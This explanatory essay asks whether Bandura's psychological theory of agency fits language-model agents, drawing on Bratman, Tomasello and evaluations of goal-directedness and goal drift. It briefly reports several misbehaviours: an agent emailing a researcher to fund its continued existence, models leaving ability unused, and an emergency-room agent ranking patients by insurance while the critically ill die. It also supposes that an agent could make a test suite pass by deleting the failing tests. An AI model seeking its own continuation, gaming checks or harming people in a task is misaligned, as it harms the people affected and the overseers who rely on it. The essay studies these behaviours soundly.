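# Whether psychological accounts of agency apply to language-model agents

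## What psychologists mean by agency and what a language-model agent is

In psychology, agency is the capacity to intentionally influence one's own functioning and circumstances, a definition that comes from the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura. His social cognitive theory explains what people do by how their thinking, behavior and surroundings affect one another. In artificial intelligence, an "agent" is a program that acts on its surroundings, and much recent research concerns agents built around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such an agent can break a job into steps, predict what a step will achieve, check the result and try something else if the result is bad. Psychologists call this agency when a person does it. Whether the term also applies to these programs depends partly on how they behave and partly on what Bandura and his colleagues meant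 by it.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, traces the informal habit of measuring "machine intelligence" against human problem-solving back to the 1950s. The comparison is harder to dismiss for newer systems, because they produce plans, forecasts and self-criticism in ordinary English, using nearly the words a psychologist would use about a person. But they learned those words from human writing, which is also a reason to be suspicious of the resemblance.

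### Bandura's four functions

In *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, Bandura (2007) wrote, "To be an agent is to influence intentionally one's functioning and life circumstances." Because this includes one's own functioning, someone who trains herself to sleep regular hours exercises agency as much as someone who changes jobs. The definition excludes the many things people do unintentionally. The encyclopedia entry *Psychology, Agency In* gives the example of a driver who runs a stop sign without noticing it. He caused the infraction but is not its agent, because he did not intend it. The entry describes an intention as a mental representation of a future course of action together with a commitment to act.

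Bandura names four core properties of agency, which he also calls functions. A man who decides in January to quit smoking can illustrate all four.

*Intentionality* means forming intentions that include plans and strategies. The man who wishes he smoked less forms such an intention when he plans to throw out his cigarettes on Sunday, buy nicotine gum and spend his breaks with the colleagues who don't smoke. (Philosophers use the same word for the fact that a thought is about something, but Bandura does not mean that.)

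*Forethought* is guiding one's present actions by goals and expected results. The man foresees that a second beer at the pub on Friday will lead to a cigarette, so for the first month he goes to the cinema instead. Bandura (2018) pointed out in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency: Pathways and Reflections*, a restatement of the theory, that a future state cannot cause anything because it does not exist yet. The man goes to the cinema because of what he now expects would happen at the pub.

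*Self-reactiveness* means watching one's own conduct, comparing it with a standard and correcting it. The man's standard is to smoke no cigarettes. On Wednesday he smokes two, is disgusted with himself, and gives the rest of the packet to a neighbour. His disgust is part of the theory, because Bandura describes people as adopting personal standards, doing what gives them satisfaction and a sense of worth, and refraining from what brings censure, including their own.

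*Self-reflectiveness* means examining one's own thinking, abilities and aims. The man asks himself whether "one won't hurt" was sound reasoning, whether he can get through a bad month at work without smoking, and whether he is quitting because he wants to or because his daughter asked. The second question concerns what Bandura calls self-efficacy, a person's belief about what they can do in a given task. Bandura gives this belief more weight than any other part of the theory because, he argues, people who doubt that their actions can produce the effects they want have little reason to begin or to persist.

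In the 2018 article, Bandura lists three main properties of agency rather than four: forethought, self-reactiveness and self-reflectiveness. Intention is still part of the account, since the article defines an agent as someone who intentionally produces effects by acting, and it includes making action plans under forethought. The shorter list therefore makes little difference to what one would have to look for. However, the new definition no longer mentions the agent's own functioning, so taken alone it would be a rather easy test to pass. The fuller 2007 definition is a better standard for machines because it includes people's management of themselves, the part of agency that Bandura spent much of his career studying.

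All this supports Bandura's larger claim, in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (2006), that people contribute to their circumstances and are not just products of them. He was arguing both against psychologists who attributed behaviour to fixed traits and against those who attributed it to the situation. In his own view, which he called triadic codetermination, what goes on in the person, what the person does, and the environment all influence one another. The smoker's resolve changes where he spends his Fridays, the company he keeps there changes how strong the craving is, and each week without a cigarette changes what he believes he can manage. He helps determine the outcome, although he did not choose how addictive nicotine is.

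*Agency*, a page on Bandura's website, distinguishes the agency a person exercises individually from collective agency, in which people pool their efforts, and proxy agency, in which someone influences others who have the knowledge or means to act on his or her behalf. A smoker who gets his doctor to prescribe a drug is using a proxy. A person who hands a job to a computer program is, on a natural reading, doing the same. But proxy agency belongs to the person who delegates, and the proxy could be a lawyer with plans of her own or a vending machine, which has none.

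### Neighbouring senses of the word

In AI the word "agent" has traditionally meant much less. By the most minimal textbook definition, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives a somewhat richer definition, in which agents act, observe the effects of their actions, and use that feedback to adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose what to do. A robot vacuum cleaner that redraws its map of the living room after bumping into a chair fits this definition. It can do so without intentions of the kind Bandura describes, standards of its own, or any estimate of its abilities. Calling a program an agent therefore does not imply that it has agency in the psychological sense.

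Psychologists distinguish agency from the *sense of agency*, which is the feeling of controlling one's own acts and, through them, events in the world. A person can have one without the other. Someone who presses the "close door" button in a lift may feel that he shut the doors even if the button is disconnected, and an experienced driver can steer home with hardly any feeling of control, though the whole trip was intentional. Bandura defines agency in terms of influence and intention, so a program's lack of such a feeling would not by itself settle whether it has agency.

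A third account, wider than Bandura's and more demanding than the engineers', comes from the comparative psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). He starts from the problem that no organism can inherit a ready response to every contingency. Some organisms therefore work as feedback control systems, which compare the state of things with a goal and act to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this too, but Tomasello's agents also decide how best to pursue the goal in their situation and monitor whether their actions are working. He distinguishes four types, which emptywheel's *Free Will Agency and Evolution* (2023), a blog summary of the book, matches with living stand-ins: goal-directed agents (lizards), intentional agents (squirrels), rational agents (great apes) and socially normative agents (humans). *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, has no agency on this account.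 The types differ in how they supervise themselves. Mammals generally have one executive tier that oversees perception and action and can, for instance, suppress a habitual response where it would be a mistake. Great apes, according to Tomasello's *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022), also have a second tier, metacognition (the monitoring and control of one's own thinking), which oversees the first tier's decisions.

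In one experiment that Tomasello reviews, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter gave chimpanzees and orangutans a choice between opaque tubes, one of which held food. Apes that had watched the food being hidden chose at once. Those that had not watched first bent down and looked into the tubes, as if they knew that they did not know where the food was. But an ape would behave the same way if it followed a much simpler rule of going to the food if it had seen it and searching if it had not. The same difficulty comes up with machines. Call's follow-up study suggests that this rule is not enough to explain the apes' behaviour. Apes that heard food rattle inside a tube chose without looking, and apes that found one tube empty took the other without checking it. Tomasello concludes that they diagnose which piece of information is missing. Other researchers think that apes monitor only a feeling of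 uncertainty and not their own thoughts. Bandura counted forethought, self-regulation and reflective self-consciousness as distinctly human and described other species as heavily governed by innate programming. On either interpretation, the ape studies make his view hard to maintain in so strong a form.

Of the two accounts, Tomasello's also leaves more room for artificial agents. He distinguishes types of agency by their self-regulatory architecture, as restated in *Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025), and an engineer might be able to copy an architecture. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) suggests as much, recommending that anyone who wants more human-like AI study biological agents and their evolution.

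### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a program that takes text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Repeating the computation yields sentences, pages or computer code. Developers train the model on enormous collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. On its own, the model produces text and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, so anything meant to affect its output must be in the text it receives.

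The rest of the agent is ordinary software called the *scaffold*. Van Duijn and colleagues call it the harness and define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The scaffold composes the model's input, reads its output, operates tools on its behalf and keeps a record of past events. It does this in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing, and no person needs to guide each step.

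Here is an invented but typical example of the loop. A programmer maintains the software of an online shop. Its *test suite* is a collection of small programs, each of which runs some part of the shop's code and compares the result with the right answer. Three of the forty tests are failing, so she starts a coding agent and gives it a one-line instruction to make the test suite pass.

1. The scaffold puts together the first input: standing instructions, a description of the available tools (reading a file, changing a file, running a command) and the programmer's request.
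2. The model returns a short plan. Find out which tests fail, read the code they exercise, repair it, run the whole suite again. The programmer's request is an *assigned goal*, one that someone else has given, and the items of the plan are *subgoals*, goals that serve as means to it. Below the plan stands a command to run the tests, in a fixed format that the scaffold recognises.
3. The scaffold runs the tests and adds the result to the record. The three failures all concern invoice totals, which come out a few cents wrong.
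4. The scaffold calls the model again, with the longer record as input. The model asks for the invoice code, receives it on the next turn of the loop, and then returns a diagnosis and a prediction: the code rounds every price before adding them up, and rounding only the total should make all three tests pass. With the prediction comes an edit to the file.
5. The scaffold makes the edit and runs the suite. One of the three tests now passes. Two still fail, and so does a fourth test that had been fine before.
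6. The input now contains both the prediction and the result that contradicts it. The model returns a remark that rounding is not the cause, a command to undo the edit, and a different approach, which is to compare the orders that fail with the orders that pass. All the failing orders turn out to include a discount code.
7. The code was subtracting the discount after tax, and it should have done so before. A second edit reverses the order, and all forty tests pass. The model returns a summary with no command in it, which the scaffold treats as the end of the job.

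Most of this run resembles agency as Bandura describes it. The plan in step 2 resembles intentionality, and the prediction in step 4 resembles forethought. Steps 5 and 6 resemble self-reactiveness, in which an agent compares its conduct with a standard and corrects any discrepancy. Self-reflectiveness is harder to find. The remark in step 6 concerns a hypothesis about the code, and the run includes no judgement of what the agent itself can and cannot do. If the repair had depended on a database that the agent could not reach, an output that noted this and asked the programmer for access would have been a candidate for self-reflectiveness.

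The resemblance is loose in other places too. The standard in step 5 comes from the people who wrote the forty tests, and no observer of the run could point to anything like the smoker's disgust on Wednesday. Training fixed the model's numerical settings, so they are the same after step 7 as before step 1, and only the record has grown. The request was also crude, because an agent that deleted the three failing tests would have made the suite pass too.

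### The argument

People who want to apply the psychologists' term "agency" to language-model agents rely on a short argument, whether or not they state it. The version below is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one author.

1. Agency in the psychologists' sense consists in performing certain functions: forming intentions, guiding action by goals and expected results, monitoring and correcting one's own conduct, and examining one's own thinking, abilities and aims.
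2. Some language-model agents perform these functions.
3. So some language-model agents have agency in the psychologists' sense.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute a premise or show that a word changes meaning partway through the argument. The conclusion does not extend to consciousness, moral responsibility or moral status unless someone shows that these come with agency.

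Premise 1 goes further than Bandura's own wording. *Agency* describes the four functions as those *through which* people exercise agency, and having the means to exercise something is not always the same as having the thing itself. A mayor exercises her authority through her signature, but someone who forges it perfectly does not gain that authority. A critic who rejects the premise on these grounds must say what else agency requires and why the four functions are not enough without it. Some say it requires life. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, for instance, presents the objection to Tomasello that psychological agency always presupposes a living organism. Others say it requires wants or needs, or goals that are the agent's own.

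Bandura would probably have said consciousness, which he called "the very substance of mental life". In the same article he complained about the models of mind that psychologists had borrowed from computing, first the mind as a manipulator of symbols and later the mind as a many-layered network of neuron-like units. In his view, all of them ran in one direction, from input through some internal process to output, and left out the person who acts on the world and changes it. A language model is a network of this general type, but the complaint is weaker evidence against its agency than it looks, because Bandura was objecting to theories of human beings and was not considering what else might be an agent. The complaint also applies less well to a model running in a loop, since a coding agent changes files, and the changed files alter its next input. Finally, Bandura describes *functional* consciousness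 as purposeful access to information and deliberate processing of it, in order to select, construct, regulate and evaluate courses of action. A functionalist, who holds that a mental state is defined by what it does whatever it is made of, would add this function to the list in premise 1 and ask whether the programs perform it. The critic's best reply is to question whether the programs' access to information is purposeful.

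Premise 2 is mostly an empirical question. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework...* (2025) treats much of what passes for agentic AI as a sophisticated facade and raises the possibility that language-model systems only mimic agency. If this is a claim about performance, it can be tested. The plan in step 2 is an intention in Bandura's sense only if it steers what the agent does next. An experimenter can replace it with a different plan, leave the rest of the record alone and see whether the agent acts differently. She can also delete the prediction in step 4 and see whether the failed tests still lead to the same change of approach. If they do, the prediction wasn't needed for that change. An agent's estimates of its own ability should rise and fall with its actual rate of success. To reject premise 2, someone would need bad results from such experiments for at least one function,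 since the premise covers all of them. If the scaffold's author wrote a rule that reruns the tests after every edit, some of the checking that looks like the agent's self-regulation was planned by the author.

The hardest objection is that each function can be given a thick description or a thin one, and neither supports both premises. On the thick description, self-reactiveness includes personal standards, satisfaction and self-reproach. Premise 1 is then very plausible, because a being that did all this, and the rest of Bandura's list in the same full sense, would surely be an agent. But premise 2 lacks support, because nobody has shown that anything in steps 5 and 6 amounts to self-reproach. On the thin description, self-reactiveness is just comparing a result with a standard and then making a correction. The coding agent plainly does that, but so does a thermostat, and few psychologists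 would accept premise 1 on that description. The argument needs an intermediate description that is full enough to count as agency and that a program could still meet.

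## Setting goals and forming intentions

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal only in the minimal sense that its switch works to restore a target temperature. The coding agent that repaired the shop's invoices had more than that. A programmer gave it a written task that left most of the work open, and it chose subgoals without being told to, such as comparing the failing orders with the passing ones. But an intention, in the psychologists' sense, is harder to abandon than a subgoal can be. A person can drop a subgoal as easily as she leaves a supermarket queue when the next one moves faster.

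An intention includes a commitment to act, which Bandura (2001), in *Social Cognitive Theory*, contrasted with merely expecting or predicting that one will act. This contrast is hard to apply to language models. Developers train a model to predict text, and it may produce "next I will run the tests" because such words usually follow a record like the one it received. From a person, the same sentence normally expresses a decision. Telling the two apart requires an account of what a commitment does that a prediction doesn't.

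### Bratman's three tests

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people have little time to deliberate and must coordinate what they do today with what they will do next week and with what others are doing. Desires alone don't provide this coordination because they can conflict indefinitely, as when a smoker wants to quit but also wants a cigarette.

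Suppose he decides on Tuesday to throw out his cigarettes on Sunday. His decision *settles a question*. He stops weighing whether to do it and turns to smaller matters, such as where to buy the gum. It also *resists reconsideration*. On Saturday night the craving gives him a reason to reconsider, but he doesn't. And it *rules out incompatible options*. When a colleague back from holiday offers him a cheap carton, he refuses without working out how much he would save, because buying it conflicts with his plan for Sunday.

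A good planner who is resistant in Bratman's sense still reconsiders a decision when the reasons are strong enough, and otherwise carries it out. If the man learns on Saturday that his doctor wants him to cut down gradually, for example, he ought to reconsider.

These tests don't mention feelings, so an engineer can try to build something that meets them. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack published such a design, for a program with limited time for reasoning. A filter compared each new option with the plans already adopted and discarded the ones that didn't fit, unless an option was important enough to override the plan. The scaffold in the invoice example has no such filter, so any settling or excluding has to happen in the model's output.

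### What goal-setting theory measures

Psychologists who study goals at work have asked which goals get people to do more. The best-known answer is Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory, which relates performance to how specific and difficult a goal is and how committed the person is to it.

A specific goal sets a definite result, such as answering forty letters by noon, unlike "do your best." Specificity alone mainly makes performance less variable, because people with a vague goal can count very different results as their best. Difficulty has a larger effect on how much people do. Performance rises roughly linearly with the difficulty of the goal until people reach the limit of their ability or give up on the goal. In a 1975 study by Latham and James Baldes, logging-truck drivers who had been told to do their best were loading their trucks to about 60 percent of the legal weight.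 With a goal of 94 percent, they reached about 90 percent within a few months.

Commitment is a person's attachment to a goal and unwillingness to abandon it. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements about taking the goal seriously or being ready to drop it. It matters most when the goal is hard, since an easy one takes little determination. People commit more firmly to a goal when they think it is important and believe they can reach it. The second condition is Bandura's self-efficacy. People can also commit to a goal they didn't set, and an assigned goal can work about as well as one they set themselves if they accept the reason for it, though whether it then counts as their own is a separate question.

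A language model could fill in the commitment questionnaire, but its ratings would be more of the same text whose reliability is in doubt. The truck drivers had effort in reserve, and the goal drew it out. This suggests a better test, which is to measure whether a language model also has unused ability.

### Ability that goes unused

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that does all it can is fully goal-directed on this definition, and a strong one that coasts is not. Their score is

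GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower (the numbers here are invented). Picking blocks at random gives 15 centimetres on average, the model could reach 17 using its full ability, and it reaches 16.5. Its score is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. A score of 1 means that the model used its full ability, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

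Nobody directly observes the result a model would achieve at full ability, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing the component skills separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five simulated blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error, typically a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would average several readings. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated a builder that made errors as large as the model's in that test and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. If the model's towers were shorter than the simulated builder's, the model had measured less carefully than it could have.

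The study tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in March and April 2025, running each thirty times for every combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, most clearly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, produced a remark that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, the maximum possible block height in the experiment.

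Encouragement helped a little, as it might with people. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement, it stayed well below its estimated ability. Another task resembled the psychologists' tests of persistence. The model had to build a tower of fifteen blocks, the tower collapsed partway up, and the model could rebuild or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness scores tended to rebuild more.

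A model can score low for reasons other than indifference to the goal. Developers also train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that measures only once may be balancing the goal against brevity and speed, much as an animal balances food against the energy spent getting it. Everitt and colleagues raise this possibility. They also have to assume that the model understands how the component skills fit together, because otherwise bad planning could explain a bad tower. The scores are now dated, and the experiment left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, because these models kept inventing the environment's replies.

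More recent work has tried to separate an agent's goal from its ability in other ways. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes experiments that changed an agent's surroundings without making its task harder. The agent still pursued its goal after these changes, and it also coped when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. But irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The experimenters also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Finding such information would show that the model represents the goal, but a person can represent a goal without intending to pursue it.

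None of this yet measures commitment in Bratman's sense. An agent with no settled plans could score a perfect 1 by working out afresh, at every step, what would best serve the goal. A test for commitment has to give the agent some reason to waver.

### Goals under pressure

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The two goals required buying different stocks. Over the simulated quarters, the agent received news reports and emails arguing for the other goal, but never an instruction to switch. The drift score was the share of the budget that the agent invested according to its goal in a run without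 these messages, minus the share it invested that way in a run with them. An agent whose share fell from 80 percent to 60 percent would score 0.2.

When the goal was stated plainly, the four models tested drifted far from profit (0.51 to 0.93) and less from emissions (0.25 to 0.37). Adding a few sentences that told the agent this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other removed most of the drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, generally considered the stronger models, responded most to the added sentences. They had also drifted further than the weaker models when plainly instructed to maximise profit.

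A fund manager whose pension clients tell her they want a different policy has a reason to reconsider, and the plain prompt didn't tell her to disregard them, so these scores don't necessarily show a lack of resolve. The emails also worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. Some of the drift may therefore come from a conflict between the assigned goal and the training.

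In a second, more revealing version of the experiment, the agent had to pursue profit so that it could cut emissions later, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this even after 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In 240 runs, its purchases never drifted from the goal, and it only occasionally failed to sell stocks it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

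To test whether the length of the record alone caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's past outputs with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. The models most likely continued whatever pattern the record contained, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

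In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of similar pressure. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund badly for 30 quarters before a newer model took over, with GPT-4o mini's record presented as the new model's own past. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, although their instructions still included the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. A person who took over from a negligent colleague might be slow to correct the problems, but wouldn't normally become negligent from reading the colleague's trading record.

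Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, which shows that an agent can stick to a goal too firmly. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20 percent chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the agent to prioritize by severity instead. Most of the newer models kept ranking by insurance. This counts as low drift, but Bratman's good planner would surely have reconsidered the plan.

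### A goal that the scaffold repeats

Much of this steadiness has a simpler explanation. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold sends the assigned goal again every time. Van Duijn and colleagues describe managing the system prompt as one of the scaffold's standard jobs. If a man obeys an instruction that a stranger reads to him every five minutes, his behaviour will look steady, but that tells us little about whether he has committed himself to anything.

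In one experiment by Menon and colleagues, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions, without sending any message about the change. The next input therefore contained an instruction to cut emissions, followed by a long record of the same model pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering mostly switched.

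After fifteen quarters of pursuing one goal, some models switched to another when a single sentence was edited. This is desirable in an obedient tool, and it suggests that the sentence had determined their behaviour all along. The models that carried on look more committed, since they kept pursuing the old goal after the instruction changed. But Qwen3-235B also picked up GPT-4o mini's drift from a record it hadn't produced, so a tendency to continue patterns explains its behaviour in both experiments, while commitment explains it in only one.

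*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes "goal persistence" as one of three dimensions on which regulators could measure an agent's agency. Goal persistence means continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles, and changing strategy where necessary. It is sensible to measure this if the concern is what an agent will do, but it is an incomplete measure of commitment, because an agent can persist in this way when the scaffold merely keeps supplying the goal.

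People store their intentions somewhere too, and it doesn't seem to matter whether the store is a brain or a text file. It does matter how the goal got there and what keeps it there. The programmer's request would sit at the top of every input even if the agent had ignored it from the start. A plan that the agent has written down is in the record because the agent put it there, and the agent can revise it.

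This suggests an experiment that none of these studies carried out. Researchers could delete the assigned goal from the system prompt after the first call, leaving only the agent's own plan. If the agent keeps working towards the goal, the plan is enough to sustain that work. Experiments on forethought can test whether a plan also steers the agent while the assigned goal is still in place.

### Agents left without a task

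The study closest to this experiment is Szeider's *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), in which the agents started with no assigned task. Szeider ran six models three times each, with ten cycles per run. The agents could store notes and write to a human operator, who could reply but not start a conversation. The system prompt read, "You have no external task and can do what you want." After each cycle, the scaffold called the model again with the full record of the run so far.

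The 18 runs fell into three groups. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked on it. In four, it ran experiments on its own processing, and in the other seven it turned to philosophical questions about its own nature. Runs of the same model tended to fall into the same group. The agent took on a project in all six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and turned to philosophy in all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Only Grok 4 had runs in all three groups.

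One of the o3 runs is the best example here of a self-set goal that lasts. The agent began by announcing that it would build a knowledge base, and took up the behaviour of ant colonies, which the system prompt didn't mention. By the fifth cycle it had proposed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repellent scent as well as an attractive one. In later cycles it worked on the mathematics, planned a test and wrote a program it couldn't run. In the tenth cycle it checked the code by hand and identified four bugs. The project lasted because the scaffold kept the agent's earlier output in the record, which preserved a choice the agent itself had made. However, nobody tried to talk the agent out of the project, so the run isn't evidence of resistance to reconsideration.

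A Gemini 2.5 Pro run suggests the opposite. To test whether it could foresee its own behaviour, the agent predicted that it would begin its ninth cycle by messaging the operator about predictability in complex systems. Instead, it began by rereading its notes about itself, and later attributed the failure to a "strong internal pull" to consult them first. This was only a prediction, and predictions about oneself can be wrong. Had it been a commitment in Bandura's sense, we would expect the agent to have sent the message, since it had the means and nothing prevented it.

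How far the agent set any of these goals itself is doubtful. The system prompt described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore, which ruled out many options, such as doing nothing. Szeider thinks training on human writing most plausibly explains the patterns, and he does not claim that the agent is really self-aware.

The same doubt applies to emails that AI agents apparently sent to philosophers and researchers, which The New York Times' *Study A.I. Consciousness?* describes (in Spanish, Infobae's *¿Estudias la conciencia en la IA?*, 2026). One agent wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin about his article on AI mentality. Another asked Toby Ord, who has written on AI and philanthropy, to help pay for its continued existence, and Ord suspected a scam. NDTV's *Why Google, Other Tech Giants Are Taking AI 'Feelings' Seriously* dates an email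 of this kind to February. Cameron Berg, who studies possible consciousness in AI, has received quite a few such messages. He believes that these systems converge on the subject of consciousness when left to themselves, though he allows that a human prankster may have written one of the messages.

The agent that wrote to Shevlin belonged to Alexander Yue, a Stanford student. He had given it internet access, an email account and a credit card, and told it that it was fully autonomous and should decide for itself what it wanted to do. Yue now thinks he may have steered it towards philosophy by addressing it as "you" and calling it autonomous, which may have activated what the model had learned from people writing about autonomy. Szeider's runs partly support Yue against Berg. If models in general converged on the subject of their own consciousness, GPT-5 and o3 should have done so, but they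 built things when given a very similar invitation. Berg does acknowledge that the agents behind such emails usually run on Anthropic's models, and the model that turned to philosophy every time in Szeider's study was also Anthropic's.

The agent took several steps that Yue had not specified when it wrote to Shevlin, including choosing him as the recipient and composing a message about his work. So it chose subgoals, and arguably a goal. It is much less clear whether the agent was committed to the inquiry. According to Infobae, it later read an Anthropic article on how such systems work and decided that it was not conscious, though Yue added that "decided" might be the wrong word.

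### The coding agent and Bratman's tests

The coding agent does best at settling questions. After diagnosing a rounding error, it went straight to an edit and never reconsidered whether to read the code. The o3 run suggests that an agent can keep building on an earlier choice for ten cycles. In contrast, when Gemini 1.5 Pro worked with blocks, its output acknowledged the need for more measurements, but the agent went on without them. The coding agent seems to settle questions over short stretches of work, but a statement about what it will do next doesn't prove that it has settled the matter.

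The evidence that agents resist reconsidering their goals differs between assigned goals and subgoals. Newer models hold to an assigned goal under considerable pressure, so the coding agent would probably keep trying to make the tests pass even if emails urged it to redesign the shop's front page. But the programmer's request is in every input, and the rewritten system prompts suggest that this may explain most of the persistence. There is hardly any evidence about the subgoals, which the agent chose itself. It gave up on rounding when the tests contradicted it, but any sensible planner would do that. A better test would be to interrupt the agent halfway through comparing the orders and tell it that a colleague has a vague hunch about the tax table. A committed planner would finish the comparison first. An agent that switched to the tax table immediately, then dropped that at the next hint,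 would not have intentions in Bratman's sense.

The coding agent ruled out an incompatible option when it undid the rounding edit before trying another repair, but the stock-trading results are less encouraging. In one of Menon and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 42 quarters, 32 with emissions as a temporary goal and ten more after the goal had changed to profit. When newer models then took over, most of them identified the right goal and put each new budget into profitable stocks. But they also kept the low-emission stocks they already held, although their instructions explicitly required them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. A coding agent with the same weakness would add a new repair and leave half of the old one in the file. This didn't happen in the invoice run, but one run is weak evidence against a failure that appeared in several models,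 so the evidence that the coding agent passes is weakest for this test.

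## Anticipating the results of action

Before it changed the rounding, the coding agent predicted that all three failing tests would pass. The prediction was wrong, but it could still count as forethought, just as a smoker's expectation of feeling better within a week of quitting can count even if it is mistaken. On Bandura's account, that depends on whether the expectation helped guide the act.

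As Bandura pointed out, the future doesn't exist yet, so only a present expectation of it can influence action. He sorted the outcomes people expect into three kinds. *Material* outcomes are physical effects, gains and losses, such as the smoker losing his cough and saving some money. *Social* outcomes are other people's reactions, such as his daughter's delight. *Self-evaluative* outcomes are his reactions to himself, such as pride if he lasts the month and disgust if he doesn't. These outcomes can conflict, as when someone turns down a well-paid job because she would be ashamed of doing it. The coding agent's forecast about the tests concerned a material outcome, as do the forecasts in the experiments below.

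### Four senses of prediction

"Prediction" can mean several things when applied to language models, and only one of them is forethought in Bandura's sense. Developers train the models to predict text, but this training alone does not show that the models have forethought.

- *Predicting the next word* is what a model does at every step. Given "the tests will now", it assigns a high probability to "pass". A phone keyboard does something similar, and nobody supposes that it is looking ahead.
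- *Preparing a later part of one's own text* means choosing the present words to suit words that will come later. A comedian does this when she mentions the vicar early because the punchline needs him.
- *Predicting what an action will do* concerns something outside the text. The coding agent's forecast could turn out false whatever the agent wrote next, because the result depended on the shop's code.
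- *Choosing an action because of such a prediction* is forethought. A man can hear that rain is coming, believe it, and still leave without his umbrella out of habit. There was nothing wrong with his forecast, but it had no effect on what he did.

Training a model to predict the next word may well give it other abilities. For example, a good way to predict how a mechanic's report continues is to work out what is wrong with the car. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model does anything like this.

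### Writing towards a rhyme

The clearest evidence that a model prepares later parts of its text comes from poetry. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published experiments on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line, and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

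The researchers used a tool that breaks the model's internal activations down into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This line also drops the phrase "like a starving", which leads up to "rabbit" but makes no sense before "habit".

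The researchers also inserted words the model had no reason to choose. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," which the model normally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they switched on a feature for "green" at the line break, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which does not rhyme with the first. In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break.

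A representation of the last word shapes the words before it, which is the structure Bandura describes. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) criticised this evidence for relying on a few persuasive examples and a closed model that outsiders can't examine. They tested 23 open models. For each one, they measured how its activations differed between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, then added that difference to its activations at the end of a poem's first line. One of Google's Gemma 2 models had been producing "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but could produce "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when pushed towards rhymes in "-ight". In another test, the researchers took second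 lines that the models had written normally, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the words before the gap had been leading up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with only a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

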